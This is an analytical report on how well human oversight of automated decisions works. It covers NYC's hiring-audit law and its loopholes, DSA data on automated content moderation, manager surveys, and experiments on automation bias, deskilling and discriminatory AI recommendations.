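New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is the best example of a rule whose scope depends on what the human does, although it doesn't itself require human oversight. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or employees for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the previous year, by comparing how often it favours people of different sexes and ethnicities. They must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Candidates may request an alternative selection process, but the law doesn't require employers to grant one.

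All of this applies only if the employer uses the tool "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal was meant to include most automated hiring tools, and that phrase narrowed it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then defined the phrase narrowly. Under its final rule, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

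An employer can't avoid an audit by calling a tool's output a recommendation, because the definition that the New York City Council adopted includes recommendations. Having a manager make the final hiring decision doesn't avoid the audit either. In the department's example, a tool that screens CVs at an early stage needs an audit.

Changing the weights is a more effective way to avoid the law. Suppose an employer gives a CV score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a work sample 30%. The law applies because the CV score has more weight than any other criterion. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 33% and 34%, the law no longer applies, though most of the same people will probably get the job.

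Scores with equal weight can also have unequal influence. Suppose a tool and a recruiter each score candidates out of 100, and the employer takes the average. The tool gives Ana 90 and Ben 50. The recruiter, who has skimmed both CVs, gives Ana 70 and Ben 72. Ana wins by 80 to 61. If the recruiter gives everyone about 70, the tool decides nearly every comparison even though it has only half the weight. Adding this nominal review takes the tool outside the law's scope but barely changes the ranking.

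The law leaves out other cases that a job applicant might expect it to cover. It applies to hiring and promotion but not to firing. A candidate is someone who has applied for a specific position, so the law doesn't cover a tool that searches a database for people to invite. The department's rule covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights, so an employer can automatically reject people without an audit by using a points formula that a human resources manager wrote by hand.

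Employers work through all these definitions themselves, and they don't have to tell anyone that they concluded their tool was outside.

### What a missing notice shows

For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led from Cornell University, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students look for the required disclosures as job applicants would. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about automated tools. Both counts are under 5% of the employers checked, but a missing disclosure does not by itself show that an employer broke the law.

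But some of the 391 employers may not have used an automated tool, and others may have used one outside the law's definition. Some may have notified candidates directly, since the law requires a public summary of the audit but doesn't require the notice to appear on a website. Others may have wrongly decided that the law didn't apply, or ignored it. An applicant who looks at the website sees no notice in any of these cases. The 18 audit reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the employers used a tool within the law's scope, but 6% if 300 did. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer. PYMNTS reports that the researchers attributed the low rate partly to employers' discretion over whether the law covers them.

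The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city mostly waits for complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that in one of those calls, the caller was told to send the complaint to the employer it was about.

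The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with the bias auditors' independence, their methods and the publication of results. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 came from lists of companies that had published a bias audit. These employers had accepted that the law applied to them, so the comparison is good evidence that the city's checks were weak, but we can learn little from it about employers who had published nothing.

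The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because a candidate who gets no notice usually doesn't know that a tool screened her and so has no reason to call the hotline. An employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't cover its tool therefore also removes the most likely source of a complaint.

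The law remains in force, and New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The case for a narrow scope

Lawmakers have good reasons not to regulate every tool used in making a decision. The New York City Council excluded spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets because, without some threshold, a manager might need an independent audit just to sort applicants by surname in a spreadsheet. When Newsom vetoed the earlier California bill, he objected that it would impose notice requirements on businesses using even the most innocuous tools. People also aren't always the better overseers. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of monitoring an electricity network, where the amount of data and the accuracy required are far beyond human capability.

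A narrow scope can also improve the reviews that remain. Spending five minutes on each of the benefits office's 100,000 yearly claims would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time caseworkers. If the rule covers only refusals, and there are 8,000 of those, the same five people can spend about an hour on each, enough to phone the claimant and open every document. But nobody would review the cleaner's claim, because her benefit was cut rather than refused.

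The GDPR's exceptions have a different justification. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that in each, something else is supposed to protect the person, such as their consent, a contract they chose to enter, or a decision by the legislature. This justification is more convincing for someone who picks an online insurer from a dozen than for someone who needs a loan and finds that every bank uses the same kind of score.

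These arguments support covering fewer decisions, but a narrow rule doesn't have to make employers judge whether it covers them by how much they rely on a tool. It can have a boundary that outsiders can check. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses partly provides such a boundary, since anyone can tell that a system is for hiring, even if its provider later claims an exception. Illinois has also taken a different approach from New York City. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January its employers have had notice duties for AI in employment decisions and may not use it to discriminate. An inspector could establish from a company's software contracts whether it uses AI to choose staff. To find out whether a CV score counted for more than an interview, the inspector would have to obtain the scores, interview marks and final choices and compare them.

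## How many decisions are made without a person

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services, requires online platforms to record whether a person took part in a decision, which most organisations don't have to do. When a platform removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account, it must send the user a "statement of reasons". It must also file a copy in a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The database covers only one kind of decision, but it is the best available record of deployed autonomy, the extent to which systems in real use decide or act without a person's approval.

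### What the platforms record

In each statement, the platform must report whether software detected the content and label the decision "fully automated", "partially automated" or "not automated". If software flags a video and a moderator watches and removes it, the detection was automated but the decision wasn't. A simple filter for banned words would also count as automation, even though it doesn't involve AI. The database leaves out the content itself, so an outsider can't check whether a decision was right.

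In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. The platforms labelled 43% of the decisions described in these statements as fully automated, which is about 1.6 billion, or 9 million a day.

The 43% figure does not represent a typical platform, because a few marketplaces file most of the statements. According to Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a personal site built on the Commission's data, Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. The eight largest social media platforms together file about 105 million statements a month. If Google changed how it labels its removals, the overall share could change substantially even if no social network changed its practices.

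Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed all 630 million statements that those eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025. They compared the statements with the platforms' transparency reports, which summarise the same moderation every six months. Five of the platforms show how much the labels vary:

| Platform | Statements filed | Label in the database | The platform's own transparency report |
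|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated | A similar automated share |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partially automated | Very high levels of solely automated moderation |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| X | 0.2 million | Nearly all not automated | 20.9 million actions on X's own initiative, none of them in the database |

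Facebook reports that it never removes anything automatically, while TikTok reports doing so nine times out of ten. Much of the difference probably comes from the labels. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the database's technical specification, lists the three options without defining "partially". The word could mean that a moderator confirms the software's suggestion, or that software applies a moderator's ruling on one image to 5,000 copies, in which case a person has reviewed one decision in 5,000. Pinterest's decisions came a median of 372 days after the content appeared. That would fit a search for old copies, though Trujillo and colleagues don't explain the delay.

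Any total depends heavily on how platforms label their decisions. If Pinterest relabelled its partially automated decisions as fully automated, without changing its moderation, the fully automated share for all eight platforms would rise by about 27 percentage points.

X's label is the least credible. X filed statements only about illegal content, nearly all of them about synthetic media, and claimed to have made practically all of these decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. X also filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and half of its later statements arrived more than a month after the decision.

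YouTube reported nearly the same number of advertisement decisions made on its own initiative in the database (49.0 million) as in its report (48.3 million), but it gave a far higher automated share in the report. On the statistical scale the researchers used, the gap between the two shares is about as wide as the one between 50% and nearly 100%.

YouTube's counts for ordinary users' videos don't match either. Its report lists 30 million actions taken on its own initiative, while the database lists 0.17 million. Snapchat and LinkedIn also reported more than twenty times as many of these actions as they filed in the database. Calculating the share of automated decisions from the database would therefore leave out most of these three platforms' decisions about user content.

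TikTok's figure is the best supported, because both sources show a similar automated share. It implies that about 154 million decisions were made without a person in six months, or roughly 840,000 a day. TikTok says that 97.6% of the items its automated moderation picks out break the rules, a measure called precision. If that rate held for all 154 million decisions, about 3.7 million would have been wrong.

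### A person for those who complain

The DSA lets platforms automate the first decision but requires human involvement when a user complains. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, argues that this wording seems to let staff supervise the overall process without examining every complaint, which would put a person on the loop. Under that reading, software could still reject a complaint that no one had read.

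Pingen reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that users contested 165 million moderation decisions in the Act's first two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. This isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people mostly complain when they think a decision was wrong, and many with valid objections never complain. Nobody can use the database to find out whether automated decisions are reversed more often than human ones, because a statement has no field for a later reversal.

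A legislature might require human review at the complaint stage because there are far fewer complaints than original decisions. If a moderator spent one minute on each of the 165 million complaints, the work would occupy about 830 full-time staff for two years, across all platforms. Spending a minute on each of the 3.8 billion original decisions would take about 77,000 full-time staff. YouTube alone reports 6,024 moderators whose work isn't tied to a language, so having a person look at every complaint seems feasible.

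### What managers report

No comparable record exists for hiring, lending, customer service or most other work. The usual substitute is a survey of managers, most often paid for by a company that sells AI products or services. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, covers the largest, which the research firm Vanson Bourne ran for Avanade. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, presents the results of Zapier's own survey. CIO Dive reports on a survey by Kyndryl, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, describes one that Harvard Business Review Analytic Services conducted for two sponsors.

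| Sponsor and what it sells | Who answered | What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avanade (technology consulting) | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Whether their teams' AI can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI |
| Zapier (automation software, including an approval feature) | 518 US executives at companies with an AI governance policy | How much of the AI's work people approve | 15% none; 30% only high-stakes actions; 29% most actions; 26% every action that is feasible to review |
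| Kyndryl (IT services) | 1,100 business and technology leaders in eight countries | Whether AI can read and change core systems autonomously | Two-thirds have given it this access |
| Workato (automation software) and Amazon Web Services (cloud computing) | 603 business and technology leaders | What work they trust AI agents to do | 6% fully trust them with core processes; 43% only with limited or routine tasks; 39% only under supervision or outside core processes |

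These results can't be averaged or ranked, because each survey measured something different. Suppose the manager of the imaginary benefits office answered all four. Her system cuts awards overnight by itself, but caseworkers approve every refusal. She would be in Avanade's majority because the AI can act without routine review, and in Kyndryl's two-thirds because it changes payment records. In Zapier's survey, she might choose "only high-stakes actions" if she considers refusals high-stakes and cuts minor. She could also tell Harvard's researchers that she trusts AI only with routine tasks, because she sees the cuts as routine. The same office could therefore be an example of runaway autonomy or of caution, depending on the survey.

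Another problem with Avanade's question is that it covers some technology that has always run unattended. Robotic process automation, for which the figure was 56%, often means software that follows fixed instructions, such as copying invoice totals from one program to another. The figure was highest for chatbots, at 59%, but managers at the other 41% of companies are unlikely to approve every reply a chatbot sends. Respondents were probably thinking of something larger than a single output, and they may not all have been thinking of the same thing. They were also describing their own teams, so the results show what managers believe is happening. Of the same respondents, 45% believed that their people use AI output without checking it.

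Zapier's survey is clearer about how much approval takes place, but it counts companies, not decisions. A company whose AI takes 100 actions a week, all without approval, would fall in the 15% with full autonomy. A company whose AI takes 10,000, of which people approve 6,000, would fall in the 29% who approve most actions, yet its AI would take forty times as many unapproved actions as the first company's. A company can also give the strictest answer, that it approves every action that is "feasible" to review, even if most of its AI's actions happen too fast for anyone to review.

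Zapier surveyed only companies with a written AI governance policy and at least 100 employees. Companies with no policy might be more careless, or they might use so little AI that they have hardly anything to approve, so it's unclear which way this biases the 15%. The write-up also needs careful reading, because Gillespie writes that most executives want a human in the room once AI touches the budget, yet 60% were comfortable with AI approving a budget line of under $1,000 without telling them first.

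The Harvard survey shows the most caution of the four and is also the oldest, with answers from July 2025. It measured trust, but people sometimes give work to systems they distrust. For example, only a quarter of Kyndryl's respondents completely trusted their AI systems, yet two-thirds had given AI autonomous access to core systems. Only 9% of the organisations in the Harvard survey had fully deployed AI agents, so many respondents were presumably judging systems they hadn't used much. Kyndryl's access figure could instead overstate how many decisions are made without a person, because an agent with permission to change a customer's record may still have to wait for someone to approve the change.

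Even an accurate count of approvals would be weak evidence of their quality. In *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, Dayanand reports a Harris Poll of 800 senior executives for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. In the poll, 72% would approve an agent's critical decision even if they couldn't review the reasoning behind it, and only 5% could trace their agents' decisions from start to finish. A company run by such executives could still report in Zapier's survey that people approve most of what its AI does.

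### Is deployed autonomy growing?

None of the four surveys includes a repeated question about autonomy. The closest is Kyndryl's, in which the share of technology leaders who called AI fully integrated into their core business processes rose from 35% to 57% in a year. But a bank could integrate AI into every loan application and still have an officer decide each one. More than four-fifths of the technology leaders in Kyndryl's survey also expected autonomous agents to make decisions that materially affect the business within the next year, but this is a forecast, and the respondents' employers are buying the technology.

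The Harvard survey's 6% from July 2025 and Zapier's 15% from July 2026 don't show that autonomy more than doubled, because the surveys measured different things. Harvard's figure is the share of leaders who fully trust agents with core processes. Zapier's is the share of American executives, at companies with a policy, who say that nobody approves the AI's work. The surveys could have produced the same two figures if they had taken place on the same day.

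The DSA database is better for showing a trend, because platforms have filed statements since September 2023. The volume of moderation on the big social networks has hardly changed. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an earlier audit by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, counted 353 million statements from the eight largest networks in the first 100 days, or 3.5 million a day, compared with 3.4 million a day in the second half of 2025. It is harder to establish whether software made more of those decisions while platforms use the labels so differently, though a single platform could be compared with itself if it kept its definitions constant.

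*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) tabulates the content removals in Instagram's first four transparency reports. Between the first report and the fourth, the automated share of removals fell from 98% to 86% because Instagram made far fewer automated removals. People made no more decisions than before. Total removals fell from 76.3 million to 6.8 million, and the number that weren't automated also fell, from 1.18 million to 0.96 million.

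Even this trend is uncertain. When Sekwenz and colleagues added up the separate categories in the first report, the sum was 71 million removals below Instagram's stated total. In the fourth report, the gap was about 148,000. Instagram gave only a lump sum for "other violations", so a change in what it counted there could account for much of the fall.

The share of decisions made without a person can also fall while the number of people affected by them rises. Suppose a company's AI makes 10,000 decisions a year and staff approve half of them. Two years later it makes 50,000 and staff approve 60%. The company can truthfully report that oversight has increased, even though the number of decisions that nobody approved has risen from 5,000 to 20,000.

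The number of decisions AI makes without a person's approval has probably grown across the economy. More companies have built AI into their core processes, and the number would have stayed level only if they had added reviewers at a similar rate. This is an inference from adoption, and nobody has measured it. An AI developer's usage logs can show a trend for its own agents, but not for a lender or benefits office that uses a different system.

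## Why human reviewers miss the AI's errors

The caseworker who approved the cut to the cleaner's award saw a plausible figure on his screen and had no particular reason to doubt it. Reviewers miss errors like this for several reasons, and each needs a different response. Some reviewers have files that lack the evidence, so giving them more time won't help. Others have stopped reading their files and would miss the error even if the evidence were there.

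### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss problems the machine did not flag. Researchers can test for it by giving people wrong advice on a task they could do unaided and checking whether they do worse than they would without the advice.

EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI-suggested category from the standard scale for reporting breast scans. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. They had the images in front of them, so missing evidence can't explain the fall.

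People may defer to a system because it handles calculations or data that they feel unqualified to question. EDPS adds that some reviewers fear personal consequences if they override a recommendation that later proves correct. The fear is reasonable, because they would have made that mistake alone, whereas they could at least blame the system if they approved a wrong recommendation.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people also defer to an AI chatbot. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. A typical question is: if a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, how much does the pen cost? A dollar comes to mind first, but the answer is 50 cents. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. Participants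 were free to ignore it, but they consulted it on more than half of the questions.

In the first experiment, participants with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it made errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer instead of working one out. It was more common among people who trusted AI more, were less inclined to think hard, or scored lower on reasoning ability.

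An overseer is there to catch wrong answers, and when the chatbot was wrong, participants did worse than people who had no chatbot. Relying on it could still raise people's overall accuracy if the effects of its right and wrong answers were the same at any error rate. In that case, the chatbot would help overall whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625.

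Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's claim that AI is now as influential in decision-making as intuition and deliberation. Three experiments with short puzzles can't establish a claim that broad.

### Rare errors

A reviewer can also catch a smaller share of errors because the AI has improved. Suppose a caseworker objects to 80% of the AI's wrong proposals and 5% of its correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, he makes 160 justified objections and 40 mistaken ones. If the AI improves until only 10 are wrong, he makes 8 justified objections and about 50 mistaken ones. Once he notices that his objections are usually mistaken, he will probably object less often, even if he stays attentive, and some of the 8 errors he would have caught will get through.

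A reviewer also has less reason to read carefully if he finds nothing wrong for weeks. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people make less effort as AI becomes more accurate, so they can make worse decisions with a better system. He tested this in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs for a software engineering job. Some recruiters received better AI recommendations than others.

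Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, recalculated the results and thinks the recruiters overrode the AI too often. By his estimate, recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations, but their changes reduced this to 74%. With the worse AI, the recruiters' good and bad changes cancelled out. Collins had to guess which statistical model produced the published figures, so his numbers are approximate. If they are right, the recruiters with the better AI did harm mostly by overriding correct recommendations, and making them more attentive might not have helped. Collins would take recruiters off simple prediction tasks like this one.

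We can't learn much from either interpretation about very rare errors. An AI that is 85% accurate is wrong in about one case in seven, which is often enough to keep a recruiter suspicious. But an official who checks payments might see one error in a thousand.

### Time pressure and caseload

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an OpenAI model's grades for 82 test answers. That left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops explored how people experience oversight, so they don't show what share of the wrong grades participants caught.

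Shaw and Nave varied time pressure in their second experiment, expecting that hurried people would rely more on the chatbot. Correct answers from the chatbot offset some of the harm of hurrying, and wrong answers still lowered accuracy. But people in the first experiment had adopted wrong answers without time pressure. Giving reviewers more time would probably help them reason, but it wouldn't eliminate automation bias.

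A heavy caseload also limits how many documents a reviewer can open. With 300 files in a seven-hour day, the benefits caseworker would have 84 seconds for each and would probably read only the summary screen.

### Too little to judge by

Some reviewers couldn't recognise the error even with unlimited time. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, cites an online laboratory experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. He concludes that people should monitor an AI system only where there is proof that their monitoring prevents harm in that particular use. This demanding standard would rule out a lot of untested oversight.

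Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer, as with Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring tool. Nobody can look up which of two applicants deserved the job, as they could the cleaner's true income, and ideas about what counts as a fair choice change over time.

Reviewers in hiring and lending also get one-sided feedback. A manager sees how the people she hired perform, but not how the people she rejected would have performed. If the AI recommends rejecting a good candidate and she agrees, she will never find out that she was wrong. She could review recommendations for years and become more confident without getting any better at catching the AI's errors.

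### Loss of skill

A reviewer who has the evidence must still be able to interpret it, and people can lose a skill they stop using. The best-known recent evidence of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. An AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the live video.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

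Skill loss is one explanation. But the researchers didn't assign doctors to the tool at random, so differences in the patients or the season could also explain the result.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between 31.9% and 36.3% almost disappears after adjustment for patients' characteristics and other factors, so it isn't a lasting improvement. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

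The Norwegian trial makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't rule out a loss among experienced doctors. Given the statistical uncertainty, their detection rate could still have fallen to about 23%. The AI also didn't help these doctors while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill.

Both studies measured how well doctors work without AI. This matters for oversight because a doctor can catch a growth that the AI has missed only by spotting it herself. Neither study measured how much a loss of unaided skill would lower the share of these growths that she catches.

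### Discriminatory recommendations

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money.

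About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade.

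The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those without an AI favoured women and Germans. The advantage for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also shifted choices against Italians.

These people often went against the AI's recommendation. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms, rather than automation bias. But the AI's small influence, repeated over about 5,700 choices in the third group, was enough to reverse which gender was favored.

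The professionals' own preferences also shaped the results. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, and these preferences had about as much influence with an AI as without one. Thirteen participants who later took part in interviews and workshops saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

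Because of the payment scheme, we can't tell from the choices alone how many participants missed the discrimination and how many saw it and accepted it. The researchers estimate that the generic AI for loans predicted repayment correctly 92% of the time and the fair one 85%, and that most participants would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. A banker who noticed the discrimination therefore had a financial reason to go along with it, and real lenders can have the same incentive.

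### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The results are in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

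| Human and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks such as writing | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

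AI usually improved people's decisions, but adding a person usually didn't help when the AI was already better. The second row of the table is encouraging for cases where the law requires a human decision. The fourth row suggests that adding a reviewer to an AI that already outperforms people will lower accuracy.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which combining people with AI was less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. Both tasks used the same design, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%.

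Out of 100 bird pictures, the AI alone got 27 wrong, and people working with the AI got 10 wrong. People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%, and more if they also spoiled some correct answers. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled four more answers per 100 than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding who is right when the AI disagrees.

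AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2023, so there are probably more tasks now where a human reviewer lowers average accuracy. But average accuracy counts every error equally. A pharmacist who prevents one fatal overdose and wrongly delays two harmless prescriptions lowers the average, but most patients would still want her to check their prescriptions.

People have also caught AI errors outside the laboratory. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, by researchers who are otherwise pessimistic about oversight, mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger, child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, and chatbot users who easily spotted factual errors. In each case the person probably had a source of information besides the system's output, such as a view of the road or their own knowledge of the subject.

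### Remedies for the individual reviewer

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's is one way to protect their independence. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* indirectly supports this. It describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, which found that combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone, because humans and AI make different kinds of errors.

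Suppose a doctor and an AI are each wrong in 20% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong in only 4% of cases, so comparing their answers would reveal most of the errors. If the doctor sees the AI's answer first and copies it, both are wrong in the same 20% of cases, and comparing their answers reveals none of the errors.

In the benefits office, the caseworker would calculate the cleaner's income from her documents before the system showed its total. He would probably get half the system's figure and look for the reason. But he would be doing the whole job himself, which the office bought the system to avoid. The office could ask for independent calculations only in a sample of cases or for large cuts. Asking one busy official to write down a number first is also different from pooling many diagnoses, and he may do it carelessly if he knows the system's answer is coming.

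Explanations are a more popular remedy, but the evidence for them is poor. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, and suggest that researchers give them less attention. The EDPS, however, recommends showing confidence levels to reduce automation bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the on-screen explanation showed that the AI used gender, and people still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Researchers report in The Parliament Magazine that participants in their experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

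Practice might work better if people found out when they were wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and received feedback after each question. This may have reduced their surrender to the chatbot somewhat, but its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. Training on known-wrong cases provides the same kind of feedback, because the trainer can show a reviewer which errors she approved. It could also let her practice on errors she would otherwise see once a year. The puzzle results suggest she would still miss some, and a reviewer trained on duplicated wages may not notice a misread date of birth. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would address errors visible only across many cases.

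Faas and colleagues suggest making reviewers' work more varied and meaningful. Their participants preferred to decide borderline grades, or to look for undeserved points using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses, rather than check every answer in turn. This seems sensible, but the workshops produced design ideas and didn't test whether more interesting work helps reviewers catch more errors.

Another option is to give the person a different job. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, these combinations did better than the person or the AI alone (g = 0.22), but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

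### How far the experiments apply to paid work

Many of these studies used unusual reviewers or artificial tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments on doctors, students and online workers. Most of the experiments used software that the researchers had built themselves, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the tasks may not represent how organisations use AI. Shaw and Nave's participants solved puzzles. The Joint Research Centre recruited real professionals, but they earned about €4 to €6 and saw only a short list of attributes for each applicant. In the follow-up workshops, participants found the set-up relevant to their jobs but questioned the choice of attributes and the format of the recommendations.

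Real reviewers have some advantages over these participants. They may know how the system tends to behave after a few months, and they can phone the claimant or ask a colleague. A mistake could also have worse consequences for them than losing a few euros. But an experiment lasts about an hour and the AI is often wrong, so participants have less time to get bored and more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who has spent years approving nearly flawless output. Experimenters also don't usually set a daily quota or ask for a written justification of every override.

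Automation bias probably carries over to paid work, since it affected experienced radiologists reading mammograms as well as people solving puzzles. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The 15-point loss in the chatbot experiment depended on the questions, the chatbot and the participants' freedom to choose whether to consult it, so it would be a poor estimate of how many wrong benefit cuts a caseworker approves.

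## What case records show about human review in benefits, policing, insurance and platform work

Records of real reviews can fill some of the gaps that experiments leave, but few are public. Most of those became public because a ministry released figures, a journalist obtained internal documents or someone sued, which makes failures easier to find than successes. The software in these cases is mostly simple. Much of it adds up points or matches codes, and none of it is a language model, but the reviewers still had to accept or change a computer's result.

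### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's labour ministry gave job centres a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by how employable they seemed. About one in three were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most training and employment schemes, and they couldn't appeal. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes the system as an advisory tool, at least at first, with job-centre staff making the final decision.

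Counsellors almost never used their power to change a profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half knew how to do it and had been willing to.

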